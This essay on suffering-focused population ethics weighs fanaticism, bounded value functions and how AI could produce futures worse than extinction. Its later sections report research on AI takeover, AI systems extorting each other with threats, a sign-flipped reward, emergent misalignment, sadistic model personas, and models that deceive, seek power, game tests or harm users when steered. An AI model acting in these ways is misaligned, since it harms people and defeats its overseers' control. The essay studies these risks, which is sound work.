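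The example, called the Fanatical Reverse Very Repugnant Conclusion, builds on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than a great many horrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living. The reverse version swaps good and bad, so a great many blissful lives together with enough barely bad ones are worse than a population in agony. The fanatical version makes the barely bad lives a remote possibility instead of a certainty.

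To see this with smaller numbers, let B in the example function measure the amount of suffering, and suppose a barely bad life contains a thousandth as much as a life of agony. A trillion lives of agony have a value of −1,000. The blissful alternative is worth at most 100, minus the expected badness of the barely bad lives. If the probability of those lives is one in a trillion, the blissful alternative is worse than the trillion lives of agony once there are more than about 10^27 barely bad lives, a thousand times the number of future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

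The total view has the same implication, although it takes more barely bad lives because the bliss counts for more. So the result doesn't show that asymmetric views are worse than the total view. MacAskill objects that people adopt a ceiling to avoid fanaticism and repugnant conclusions, but this implication combines both.

One could remove the repugnant part separately. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) explores theories on which wellbeing has an important dimension and a trivial one. If a horrible life is bad in important ways and a barely bad life only in trivial ways, then no number of barely bad lives is worse than a population of horrible ones. But the fanatical part would remain, because Satan could threaten more lives of agony.

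### Trading with the devil

Is there a plausible way to avoid fanaticism about suffering? Beckstead and Thomas present the 50,000 trades described earlier as a devil's offers to a dying person, each for a much longer happy life at slightly worse odds. They prove that any theory must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory ends up with a minute chance of an enormous payoff. A timid theory at some point rejects an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.

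The same paradox arises for suffering. Suppose someone faces a chance of less than one in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. The devil offers to divide the length of the suffering by ten in exchange for a very slightly higher probability of it, and then keeps repeating the offer. Each deal seems excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person faces one year of suffering for certain, instead of a gamble that would almost surely have led to no suffering. On a negatively reckless theory, the person should accept every deal. On a negatively timid theory, the person should reject one of the deals, even if it cut the suffering by a factor of a trillion.

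If the value of a gamble is its expected value, an asymmetric view with a ceiling is timid about goods and reckless about bads, so it faces the problems of both timid and reckless theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories are far too risk-averse. To adapt their example to the example function, suppose a coin flip leads either to 9,900 billion good lives or to 10 billion bad ones. On this view, no increase in the number of good lives could justify raising the number of bad lives from 10 billion to 11 billion, because the expected value starts at 44.5 and would always be below that with 11 billion bad lives.

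Timid theories don't avoid long shots either. In another of their cases, historians in a utopia are almost sure that past generations were very happy, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose there were 9,900 billion good lives if the historians are right, and none if the conspiracy theory is right. One project would add a billion good lives if the historians are right, which adds 0.0001 on the example function. Another would add 100 million if the conspiracy theory is right, which adds about 0.1. The second project is better in expectation even if the conspiracy theory has only a 1-in-500 chance of being true.

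Still, Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for suffering than for happiness, partly because it requires seeking out risks of terrible outcomes. If they are right, someone who already limits how good an outcome can be has reason not to limit how bad it can be as well.

### A gamble worse than all its outcomes

Negative recklessness has a further problem, which a variant of the St. Petersburg game shows. In the original game, Nicolaus Bernoulli imagined flipping a coin until it lands on heads and paying a prize that doubles with each flip. In the negative version, the number of bad lives doubles:

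| First heads on flip | Probability | Bad lives (billions) | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | −1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | −1 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | −1 |

Every row subtracts 1 and the rows never end, so the expected value is minus infinity. If we replace the first 30 rows with the best possible future, the chance of utopia is about 99.9999999%, but the expected value is still minus infinity because the remaining rows add up to minus infinity.

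The gamble is worse than every possible outcome of it, since each outcome involves only a finite number of bad lives. Suppose we play once and get 1,024 billion bad lives. We should be relieved, and should refuse to exchange that result for a second, identical gamble. The same is true of any other result. So the second gamble is worse than every possible result of the first, even though the two gambles are equally bad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory, including those that reject expected value, conflicts with basic principles in a similar way.

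The gamble also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. That axiom implies that if utopia is better than extinction and extinction is better than some gamble, then a chance of utopia, with the gamble otherwise, is better than extinction if the chance is high enough. When the gamble has a value of minus infinity, no probability short of certainty is high enough. This matters because the scale on which extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 depends on the theory's axioms. We can keep both the scale and an unlimited downside by considering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but then the theory assigns no value to some risks we can easily describe.

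Some of those risks may be real. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) models a civilisation that spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may die out or found new ones. In the simplest version, a future at least a hundred times as large is only about ten times less likely, so the expected size of the future is infinite. The average life could be good or bad. On the total view, the expected value is undefined because it combines an infinite positive part with an infinite negative one. On the example function, the positive part is at most 100, so the expected value is minus infinity for any option that leaves some chance of such a future.

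Wilkinson notes that expected utility gives usable answers if the curve flattens enough in both directions. He would rather keep value linear. He proposes leaving out the same small share of probability at the best and worst ends, calculating the expected value of the rest, and letting the omitted share shrink towards zero. Very good outcomes can then offset very bad ones. A ceiling on value prevents this, so the method gives minus infinity as well.

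### Unlimited losses in economics

Economists face a similar problem because they often use a utility function for consumption that is limited above and unlimited below. One such function is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, so today's utility is −1. Doubling consumption raises utility to −0.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 0. But falling to 1% of today's consumption lowers it to −100. A gamble with a 99% chance of unlimited consumption and a 1% chance of that fall is therefore no better than staying where we are.

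Martin Weitzman (2009) applied this kind of function to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. People have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited evidence, and he showed that this can leave so much probability on extreme losses that there is no limit to what society should sacrifice now to secure a little more consumption later. He called this the dismal theorem. Assuming a minimum level of consumption restores a limit, but that limit depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

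Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch (2014) replied in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* that utility should have both an upper and a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas trace a related point, that unbounded utility conflicts with the continuity axiom, back at least to Arrow's work in 1965.

A lower limit is plausible for consumption. Nobody can consume less than nothing, and people regularly accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which suggests that they see a limit to how bad even death is. In an asymmetric view, badness can grow without limit because the number of victims can, even if each victim's suffering is limited. Arrow and Priebsch's reply therefore doesn't apply unless additional victims matter less.

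### Cheap suffering

With a floor, further bad lives do matter less, which is why a few good lives could make up for any number of them in the earlier example of a world near the floor. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

Joint aggregation avoids it when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain, as the earlier coin flip showed. In another example, from MacAskill, you think you are equally likely to be in an empty universe or in one with an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can take an action that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. With a floor, the action is better as long as the second universe already contains enough suffering.

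Suppose the floor is −1,000, as before, and a barely good life is worth a thousandth of an ordinary good one. Adding that life to the empty universe raises its value by about 10^−12. If the other universe already has 10^20 bad lives, a trillion more lower its value by only about 10^−13. The gain is ten times as large as the loss and just as likely, so the floor and expected value together imply that you should take the action, whichever method of aggregation you use.

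MacAskill therefore thinks we have to accept fanaticism, accept that some suffering barely counts, or give up maximizing expected value. Without a limit on badness, any risk, however small, can outweigh a utopia if it involves enough suffering. A limit prevents this, but only by making further suffering eventually count for almost nothing. If badness instead grew without limit but ever more slowly, such as with the square root of the number of victims, each new victim would count for less and less, but large enough threats would still outweigh everything else.

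Limits on value also conflict with the interests of the people affected, if a person's interest under uncertainty is their expected wellbeing. Kosonen shows that combining additive value with bounded utility can favor options that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose a trillion people will each suffer one unit of misery unless we flip a coin, in which case they will either all escape or all suffer 2.1 units. The coin flip is worse for everyone, since it raises each person's expected misery to 1.05 units. But with the floor of −1,000, it improves the expected value from −500 to about −339. Treating misery as linear avoids the conflict in this case, but a ceiling on the good causes the same kind of conflict over happiness.

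### How far away should the floor be?

MacAskill suggests reducing the problem by making the floor astronomically low and keeping the curve almost straight until it nears the floor. Additional suffering would then count for little only in worlds so extreme that our intuitions about them may be unreliable. The table shows what different floors imply if the ceiling is 100 and badness follows the same curve as before. The middle column is the survival threshold from the previous section, with the floor as the value of the very bad future.

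| Floor | Smallest risk that could outweigh a utopia | Bad lives at which a new victim counts a quarter as much as the first |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1 in 11 | 10^12 |
| −10^12 | 1 in 10^10 | 10^21 |
| −10^30 | 1 in 10^28 | 10^39 |
| None | any risk | never |

A nearby floor prevents fanaticism but discounts the victims of futures we might actually face. Even with a floor of −10^12, another victim in a world with 10^24 bad lives counts for only about a millionth as much as the first. With a floor of −10^30, that victim counts almost in full, but a risk of one in 10^27 could still outweigh a utopia. This floor does block the case with Graham's number, which may satisfy someone who objects only to probabilities that small. Nothing about suffering itself seems to explain why the floor should be in one place rather than another.

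### Ignoring very small probabilities

The remaining way out is to change the decision rule. In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. A simple version of this rule fails because we can describe any outcome in so much detail that its probability falls below the threshold. A one-in-ten risk of a terrible future consists of countless slightly different terrible futures, each extremely unlikely.

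Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. This fixes the problem of detailed descriptions, but it ranks some risks strangely near that threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a risk just below it that 10^80 people will be tortured is less bad than a risk just above it of one mildly bad life. The theory is also still fanatical above the threshold, where a risk of 1.1 in a million can outweigh any utopia if there are enough victims.

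Ignoring small probabilities can also make someone pay for a plan and then pay again to undo it. Suppose you would give up a small benefit to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of a hell. Then suppose the choice will matter only if some event with a 5% probability occurs. The overall risk is now 1 in 2 million, which is below your threshold for ignoring risks, so you would pay to take the small benefit instead. If the event occurs, the risk is 1 in 100,000 again and you would pay to switch back. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, and Kosonen considers a money pump of this kind a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

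Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a less demanding rule based on stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of reaching each level of value. When we are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, this rule supports many of the same gambles as expected value, but it doesn't require us to act on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme outcomes. It could therefore permit someone to ignore Satan's threat without limiting how bad the threatened outcome would be. However, the rule leaves some options unranked, so it may not determine whether ignoring the threat is better than giving in.

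### Accepting the result

People make sacrifices to avoid small chances of great loss. In one of Russell's examples, a woman with a minor cough misses her mother's birthday to avoid a slight chance of giving her grandfather COVID-19. She is probably giving up something important for nothing, yet her choice seems right. Negative fanaticism extends this reasoning to much smaller probabilities and much larger losses. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions may mislead us in such cases, because the quantities are hard to comprehend and we naturally suspect a trick.

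Physics may also limit the damage. If humanity can affect 10^22 stars, and a star system full of misery subtracts 100, as assumed earlier, then no future we could cause is worse than about −10^24. A risk below one in 10^22 could then never outweigh a utopia. This limit has none of the drawbacks of a floor in the value function, since every victim still counts in full. But it is only as certain as our physics. Wilkinson mentions speculative theories on which a civilisation could create new universes, and anyone who gives these even a small probability must consider much more suffering.

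Infinite suffering would pose a harder problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest further assumptions, reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good, and they note that negatively reckless theories have similar problems with infinite bads. Almost any action might slightly change the probability of infinite suffering, and we usually have no idea in which direction. They consider the reply that helping our descendants survive and flourish is probably also the best way to make infinite goods possible. That reply is less reassuring about suffering, because an advanced civilisation that could create infinite happiness might also be able to create infinite misery.

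But the case for worrying about very bad futures doesn't have to depend on probabilities this small. In the previous section, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of a future with a million billion bad lives mattered as much as a 10% risk of extinction. Ignoring anything below one in a million would leave most of that risk in place, and a floor of −10^12 would hardly change the future's value. These remedies undermine the priority of very bad futures only if that priority depends on much smaller risks or much larger amounts of suffering.

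## How could AI bring about a future worse than extinction?

Most accounts of how a million billion bad lives could come about involve AI. An AI much more capable than people might spread through space and create more minds than any human society could. In the most familiar AI catastrophe, the AI takes control and humanity dies out. On an asymmetric view, how bad this is depends mainly on what the AI does next. If it never creates anything that can suffer, the future scores 0 on the example function, at most 100 below the best possible future. If it creates a million billion suffering minds, the future scores −1,000,000.

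Even that number may be too low. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them had a bad life, the future would score about −10 million, however happy the others were.

How an AI fails can therefore matter more than whether it fails. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and that otherwise we get the best possible future. Suppose also that one takeover in a thousand leads to a million billion bad lives, and the rest lead to an empty world. On the example function, cutting the chance of a takeover from 10% to 9% is worth 11. Halving the share of takeovers that lead to mass suffering, while the chance of a takeover stays at 10%, is worth 50. On the total view, if the good future also contains a million billion lives, the first change is worth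 about 10,000 and the second is still worth 50.

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend, which may not include hurting anyone, while a malevolent AI aims to make others suffer. A malevolent AI may still be aligned with its developer if that developer is a sadist. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* and Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) both distinguish "incidental" s-risks, which are unintended results of pursuing large-scale goals, from "agential" ones, in which powerful beings cause harm on purpose. Both also mention natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals, which can occur without any agent causing them.

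### Suffering as a by-product

Almost any large-scale goal would give an AI a reason to expand into space, where it could get more matter and energy. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists some things such an AI might build there, including worker robots, factories, and supercomputers that simulate Earth's history for scientific purposes. If some of these contained minds that could suffer, an AI with no concern for suffering would let them suffer for even the slightest benefit to its goal.

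Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might create workers that feel pain. Pain guides animals away from damage, and since evolution arrived at it, it may be the simplest way to do that. An AI that needed robots or software agents to avoid certain situations might find the same solution. Humans evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but an AI with no rivals or partners might have no comparable reason to care about its workers.

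These workers might not have pleasures to make up for their pains. Sotala and Gloor draw on Barbara Fredrickson's psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient specialists might have little use for positive emotions. This is speculative because it assumes that positive and negative emotions would play the same roles in artificial minds as in human ones.

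Sotala and Gloor discuss a second source of by-product suffering, which Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. Simulating the evolution of life on Earth could also reproduce the suffering of wild animals.

Factory farming is the nearest existing parallel. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, though few of them wanted the animals to suffer. Sotala and Gloor credit Ben West with the reply that if people are "not evil, just lazy", cruel practices should disappear once a kinder method is cheaper, as might happen with meat grown from cells. But the outcome then depends on whether the kinder method is also the more efficient one. Bostrom points out that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be the most productive. Robin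 Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but as Sotala and Gloor note, his argument relies on economic pressure favoring wellbeing.

An AI that gives weight to suffering could still create a great deal of it. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space means the loss of 10^14 potential lives. An AI that acted on this estimate and the total view could accept almost as many lives that are as bad as those would be good, in order to save one second. It might do this, perhaps, by using robots that suffer instead of taking the time to design ones that don't. On the example function, no number of good lives could make up for that many bad ones. So developers who accepted the total view could build exactly the AI they wanted and still bring about a catastrophe by the standards of an asymmetric view.

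Minds that an AI creates as by-products might also be happy, as the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes. Equal numbers of happy and miserable minds would cancel out on the total view or a joint view, but not on a view that aggregates happiness and misery separately. Someone who aggregates them separately therefore has much more reason to fear an indifferent AI, even one that produces as much happiness as misery.

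All of this depends on whether software can suffer. Sotala and Gloor observe that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an AI is to run huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, it might be rare.

Researchers have recently looked for states in language models that resemble pain. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in each tested model's internal activity that separates pain from matched control cases, with scores between 0.87 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction is partly distinct from those for fear and for negative feeling in general, and it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety similarly report that models have an internal structure that distinguishes "good" from "bad" experiences, and that this structure becomes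 more coherent in larger models.

These findings make it harder to dismiss a model's expressions of distress as surface imitation, but they don't settle whether the model feels anything. Models learn from text in which people often describe pain, so a model could acquire a detailed representation of pain, and even act on it, without feeling any.

### Threats between powerful AI systems

A second route is extortion, which requires a target that cares about suffering. If two AI systems compete for resources and only one has compassionate aims, the other could threaten to create suffering unless its rival gives way. The AI making the threat may simply want the resources and be indifferent to its victims, so it need not be malevolent.

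A threat that works causes no suffering, because it isn't carried out. But the target may refuse, perhaps because it doubts the threat or has a policy of never giving in, and the threatener may then carry out the threat to keep its future threats credible. This can happen even when both sides would have been better off with a deal, as was arguably true of many wars.

An AI with an asymmetric value function would be unusually vulnerable to threats. Under the example function, if there is more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a threatener will create a million billion bad lives, the AI should hand over everything it has to avoid that risk. Sotala and Gloor see a related problem with building an AI that falls back on reducing suffering if its main goal fails, because rival systems would then have a reason to create suffering to control it.

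Researchers now study a small-scale version of this problem. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a case in which Bob has delegated some of his decisions to an AI agent, and another agent, Alice, tries to coerce it with threats. The paper explores ways to give Bob's agent an additional goal that draws threats away from anything Bob cares about. It studies how a threatened agent behaves, so it provides little evidence about how often AI systems would make threats or carry them out.

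For a long time, the Center on Long-Term Risk's experimental work focused mainly on conflict. The center now describes two lines of research, one on cooperation failures between AI systems and one on harmful traits within them.

Threats matter most when a value function adds up goods and bads separately and sets no limit on how much the bads can count, because spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could then make a future worse than extinction.

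### Almost the right values

An AI whose goal had nothing to do with people might fill space with machinery that feels nothing, while one with nearly human values would be much more likely to fill it with minds, because people value minds. If the AI were wrong about what makes a life good, its mistake could affect all of those lives. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for futures in which an AI has mostly human values but with a flaw that drastically changes the result. They warn that such a future could contain far more suffering than one shaped by completely alien goals.

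Suppose developers tell an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong. It might create astronomical numbers of minds in conditions that don't reliably make them happy. It might also care only about minds like ours, and ignore the animals in the simulated landscapes it builds for us to enjoy.

The flaw could come from people's own values. Sotala and Gloor mention that some Victorian doctors opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from what people have approved of in the past could give such a taboo more weight than the pain.

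In another example, the developers instruct the AI to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy of their own, with no restrictions on what happens there. If eight billion people each received a planet and one in a million used it for cruelty, 8,000 planets would be used that way. Having 12.5 million victims on each would be enough to outweigh everything good on all the other planets, according to the example value function.

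The most extreme near miss is a reversal. If an AI has an accurate formula V for what humans value and tries to maximize it, a single wrong sign would make it maximize −V instead. Something similar happened at OpenAI, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes. Researchers were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters liked. The training formula rewarded high predicted ratings and penalized the model for drifting too far from ordinary English. Someone reorganizing the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

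A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model went on writing fluent English. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

The harm was trivial, and the output was too obviously wrong to go unnoticed for long. But the incident shows that a competent laboratory can make a sign error, and that a system trained to recognize what people like also contains the information needed to produce what they like least. We can't infer from it how often such errors would get past the checks on a powerful system.

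An asymmetric view would make a sign reversal worse. An AI that maximized the example function would have little left to gain once it came close to the ceiling. If the sign were reversed, each additional billion bad lives would count as a full unit of progress, so the AI would always have a reason to create more.

Near misses complicate the case for work on alignment. Complete success would prevent most of the routes described here, which is partly why Sotala and Gloor recommend the work. But partial success could turn a failure that would have left the universe empty into one that fills it with badly treated minds. On the total view, a better chance of utopia may justify that risk. On the example function, a tiny increase in the risk could cancel the gain, just as it could for work on preventing extinction.

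### Cruel people with obedient AI

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, study what could happen if the person in control of advanced AI is cruel. By malevolent people they mean those with very high levels of at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for power or gain;
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration;
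- psychopathy, which combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt;
- sadism, taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have mild versions of some of these. Althaus and Baumann focus on extreme cases, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had men who plotted against him filmed as they died and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly.

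They argue that such people often gain power, since narcissists and Machiavellians tend to be obsessed with it. They also expect malevolent leaders to take more risks, ignore warning signs in an AI project, make threats more readily, and be less willing to compromise. AI systems could inherit some of these habits, and a cruel leader would then also make the conflicts of the previous route more dangerous.

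The worst case combines a malevolent ruler with AI that works as intended. Tyrants have so far grown old and died, and have depended on other people to carry out their orders. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI as capable as people, and with technology for copying a mind onto a computer, which could make a ruler immortal. If such a ruler controlled the whole Earth, nobody would be left to restrain them. Making AI obey its operators would not prevent this future and could help bring it about.

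Political instability and extreme ideologies could explain many of the atrocities attributed to leaders' personalities. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both problems and say they are only somewhat confident in the link between malevolent leaders and broader risks to the long-term future. As evidence that personality matters, they cite leaders who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, such as Gorbachev, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. Personality and ideology are also hard to separate, because people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence.

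A ruler who takes no pleasure in pain could still cause a great deal of it on principle. Many people today think that criminals deserve severe suffering, and Sotala and Gloor point out that advanced technology could keep prisoners alive to suffer indefinitely. Public cruelty has also been popular entertainment, as in the Roman arena. Players of computer games routinely kill thousands of simulated opponents. This is harmless now, but if future game characters could suffer, the games would create far more victims than there are players. For this to happen, a society would only need to misjudge which minds can suffer, or not care.

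### An AI that wants others to suffer

Althaus and Baumann think that training might unintentionally favor behavior resembling malevolence if such behavior helped an AI succeed, especially in competition with other AI systems. Psychopathy and sadism evolved in some humans, which suggests that these traits were sometimes useful. But they might not be useful to an AI in training, because developers choose what to reward.

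The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is about how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models. According to the agenda, a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people would be better than a malicious one. This distinction matters a great deal on an asymmetric view, but it makes little sense to someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome, since both systems might kill everyone.

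The agenda treats a "persona" as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a related idea, that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Human writing contains plenty of villains, so a model presumably learns to simulate them too, and further training might bring one out by accident.

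This may be what happens in emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behavior in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by saying humans should be enslaved.

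In its first report of the effect, in 2025, the team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This comparison suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's work, as well as the sabotage itself.

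Later work shows that the effect is uneven and can spread from one model to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that how badly a model answered varied from question to question, and that its internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could also become misaligned, although this training used only numbers.

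The most direct test of cruel traits is by Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is the Dark Tetrad without sadism. Lulla and colleagues trained models to answer psychologists' questionnaires for the three traits as a highly manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person would. The smallest training set had 36 items. They also trained models on the opposite answers, and made 56 models in total from seven commercial and open ones. They then tested the models on different questionnaires and on moral dilemmas.

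| Measure | Before training | Machiavellian training | Psychopathic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Empathy item group on others' pain (1 to 5, lower means more pleasure in it) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Harmful acts endorsed when they serve no greater good | 22% | 54% | 50% |
| Harmful acts endorsed when they serve a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
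| Self-serving lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The third row is the closest to sadism. None of the training sets came from a sadism questionnaire, yet the models' answers shifted strongly towards enjoying other people's pain. Training on manipulativeness also raised psychopathy scores more than training on psychopathy did, which fits the idea that these traits tend to occur together.

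But Lulla and colleagues produced the traits on purpose, and a model that has learned to agree with callous statements may just be agreeing with other callous statements. The tests used ratings or yes-or-no choices, so a model could answer all of them as a sadist would without having any lasting aim of its own, let alone one it would give up something else to pursue. Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training may only suppress psychopathic personas without removing them.

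*The Pain Axis* comes closer to testing how models act. When researchers artificially strengthened the pain direction inside the larger models, those models chose options that harmed the user far more often than when a random direction was strengthened equally. Without the intervention, they almost never harmed the user. With it, they did so even when they gained nothing, and they chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one. They also chose to delete their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, which spite toward the user would not obviously explain. The paper's interpretation is that the intervention mostly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm. That would make a system dangerous, but the system wouldn't necessarily want anyone to suffer.

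Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risks. These experiments give some support to the worry behind that claim by showing that cruel characters are easy to bring out in a language model. They don't show that such a character would survive in a system that ordinary training had made powerful, or that it would aim to cause suffering and not just talk cruelly.

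Most other findings of misalignment have little to do with cruelty. Researchers have caught models deceiving people, flattering them, seeking power, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score. A model that cheats for a high score is pursuing something its developers did not intend, so these findings are better evidence that an AI could be indifferent than that it could be malevolent. Whether an indifferent AI would cause vast suffering depends on whether the minds it found useful could suffer, and we can't learn that from experiments on cheating.

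## How likely are very bad futures compared with very good ones?

If the very bad future contains a million billion bad lives, then under the example function survival is bad in expectation once that future's probability, given survival, exceeds 1 in 10,001. With a 10% risk of extinction, very bad futures become a larger problem than extinction at about 1 in 100,000. Nobody has a record of past civilisations from which to estimate these probabilities. People who discuss them mostly reason from what future people or AI systems are likely to want.

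### What people aim at

MacAskill's main argument for optimism, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is that people sometimes produce good things just because they are good, but "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad". He thinks even the worst atrocities have typically been side effects or means to other ends, and that sadists may also have wanted to keep power or show their status. This makes it easier to explain how a future full of long and flourishing lives might come about than how enormous numbers of people might come to live in misery across the cosmos. He concludes that "eutopia", the best possible future, is much more likely than "anti-eutopia", the worst, and that this is some reason to expect the future to be good on balance.

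Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, give a more general version of the argument. Future agents' preferences about the rest of the world might match those we would have after careful reflection, or they might favor things we regard as neutral, or exactly what we think is bad. Because there are so many possible preferences, agents whose values drifted away from ours would be far more likely to end up indifferent to our values than opposed to them, as an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would be indifferent to people's happiness.

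Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human preferences are also mostly benevolent. Societies have rules against hurting others and hardly any against helping them, so if 5% of people wanted some powerless group to suffer and 95% wanted the opposite, laws would usually keep the share who acted on the cruel preference below 5%.

Happiness or misery that agents create on purpose could matter more than its share of resources suggests. A mind designed to feel either one could produce much more of it per unit of energy than a mind designed for work. The human brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that goes into conscious experience. So even if most future agents were indifferent to the minds they used as tools, a few might deliberately create enough happy minds to outweigh the suffering that the others caused by accident.

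In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite aims. They also assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we should care about, in which case a quarter of altruistic resources would go towards relieving existing suffering. They call these numbers "wild guesses". On average, altruists would devote about 5% of their resources to relieving suffering, while the resources spent on creating suffering would equal about 2.5% of the altruists' total. Humanity would therefore prevent twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused. But the conclusion reverses if the ratio is below 20 to 1, and we can't determine whether the ratio is 40 or 10 from an argument about which motives are more common.

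A ratio of 40 to 1 would also be far too low for someone who accepts the example function. Suppose the future contains 10^24 lives and one in 41 of them is bad. On the total view, this future has 95% of the value it would have if every life were good, but on the example function its value is about −24 trillion. To be better than extinction, a future of that size would need about 10 trillion good lives for every bad one.

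### Suffering that nobody wants

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people rarely want bad things for their own sake, but they don't think this justifies optimism. Even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, some less extreme bad future could be the most likely of all. They also argue that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Anyone with a car could kill many people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many today. Bodies and ecosystems function only if many parts work together, so accidents tend to make things worse. And because people favor themselves and those close to them, they often impose large harms on strangers for smaller benefits.

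These points are more convincing about collapse than about a lasting future full of suffering. Breaking something is easy, but a million billion miserable lives would require a system that worked well enough to keep creating victims and keep them alive. Factory farming is a better precedent for such a future because it is stable and efficient. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, it did not exist in 1900. Someone in that year who correctly predicted the spread of democracy and women's rights could still have failed to foresee factory farming.

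MacAskill and Moorhouse add that past moral progress often depended on victims who could protest. Chickens can't protest, and designers could build digital minds that never complain. On the other hand, treating such minds well might be cheap, so a small minority who cared about them could pay everyone else to do it. It is less clear how much people would pay. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

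Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could be devastating. They model a future in which today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread through space. Its expected value is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives insects more weight. They put little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing those could also change the sign.

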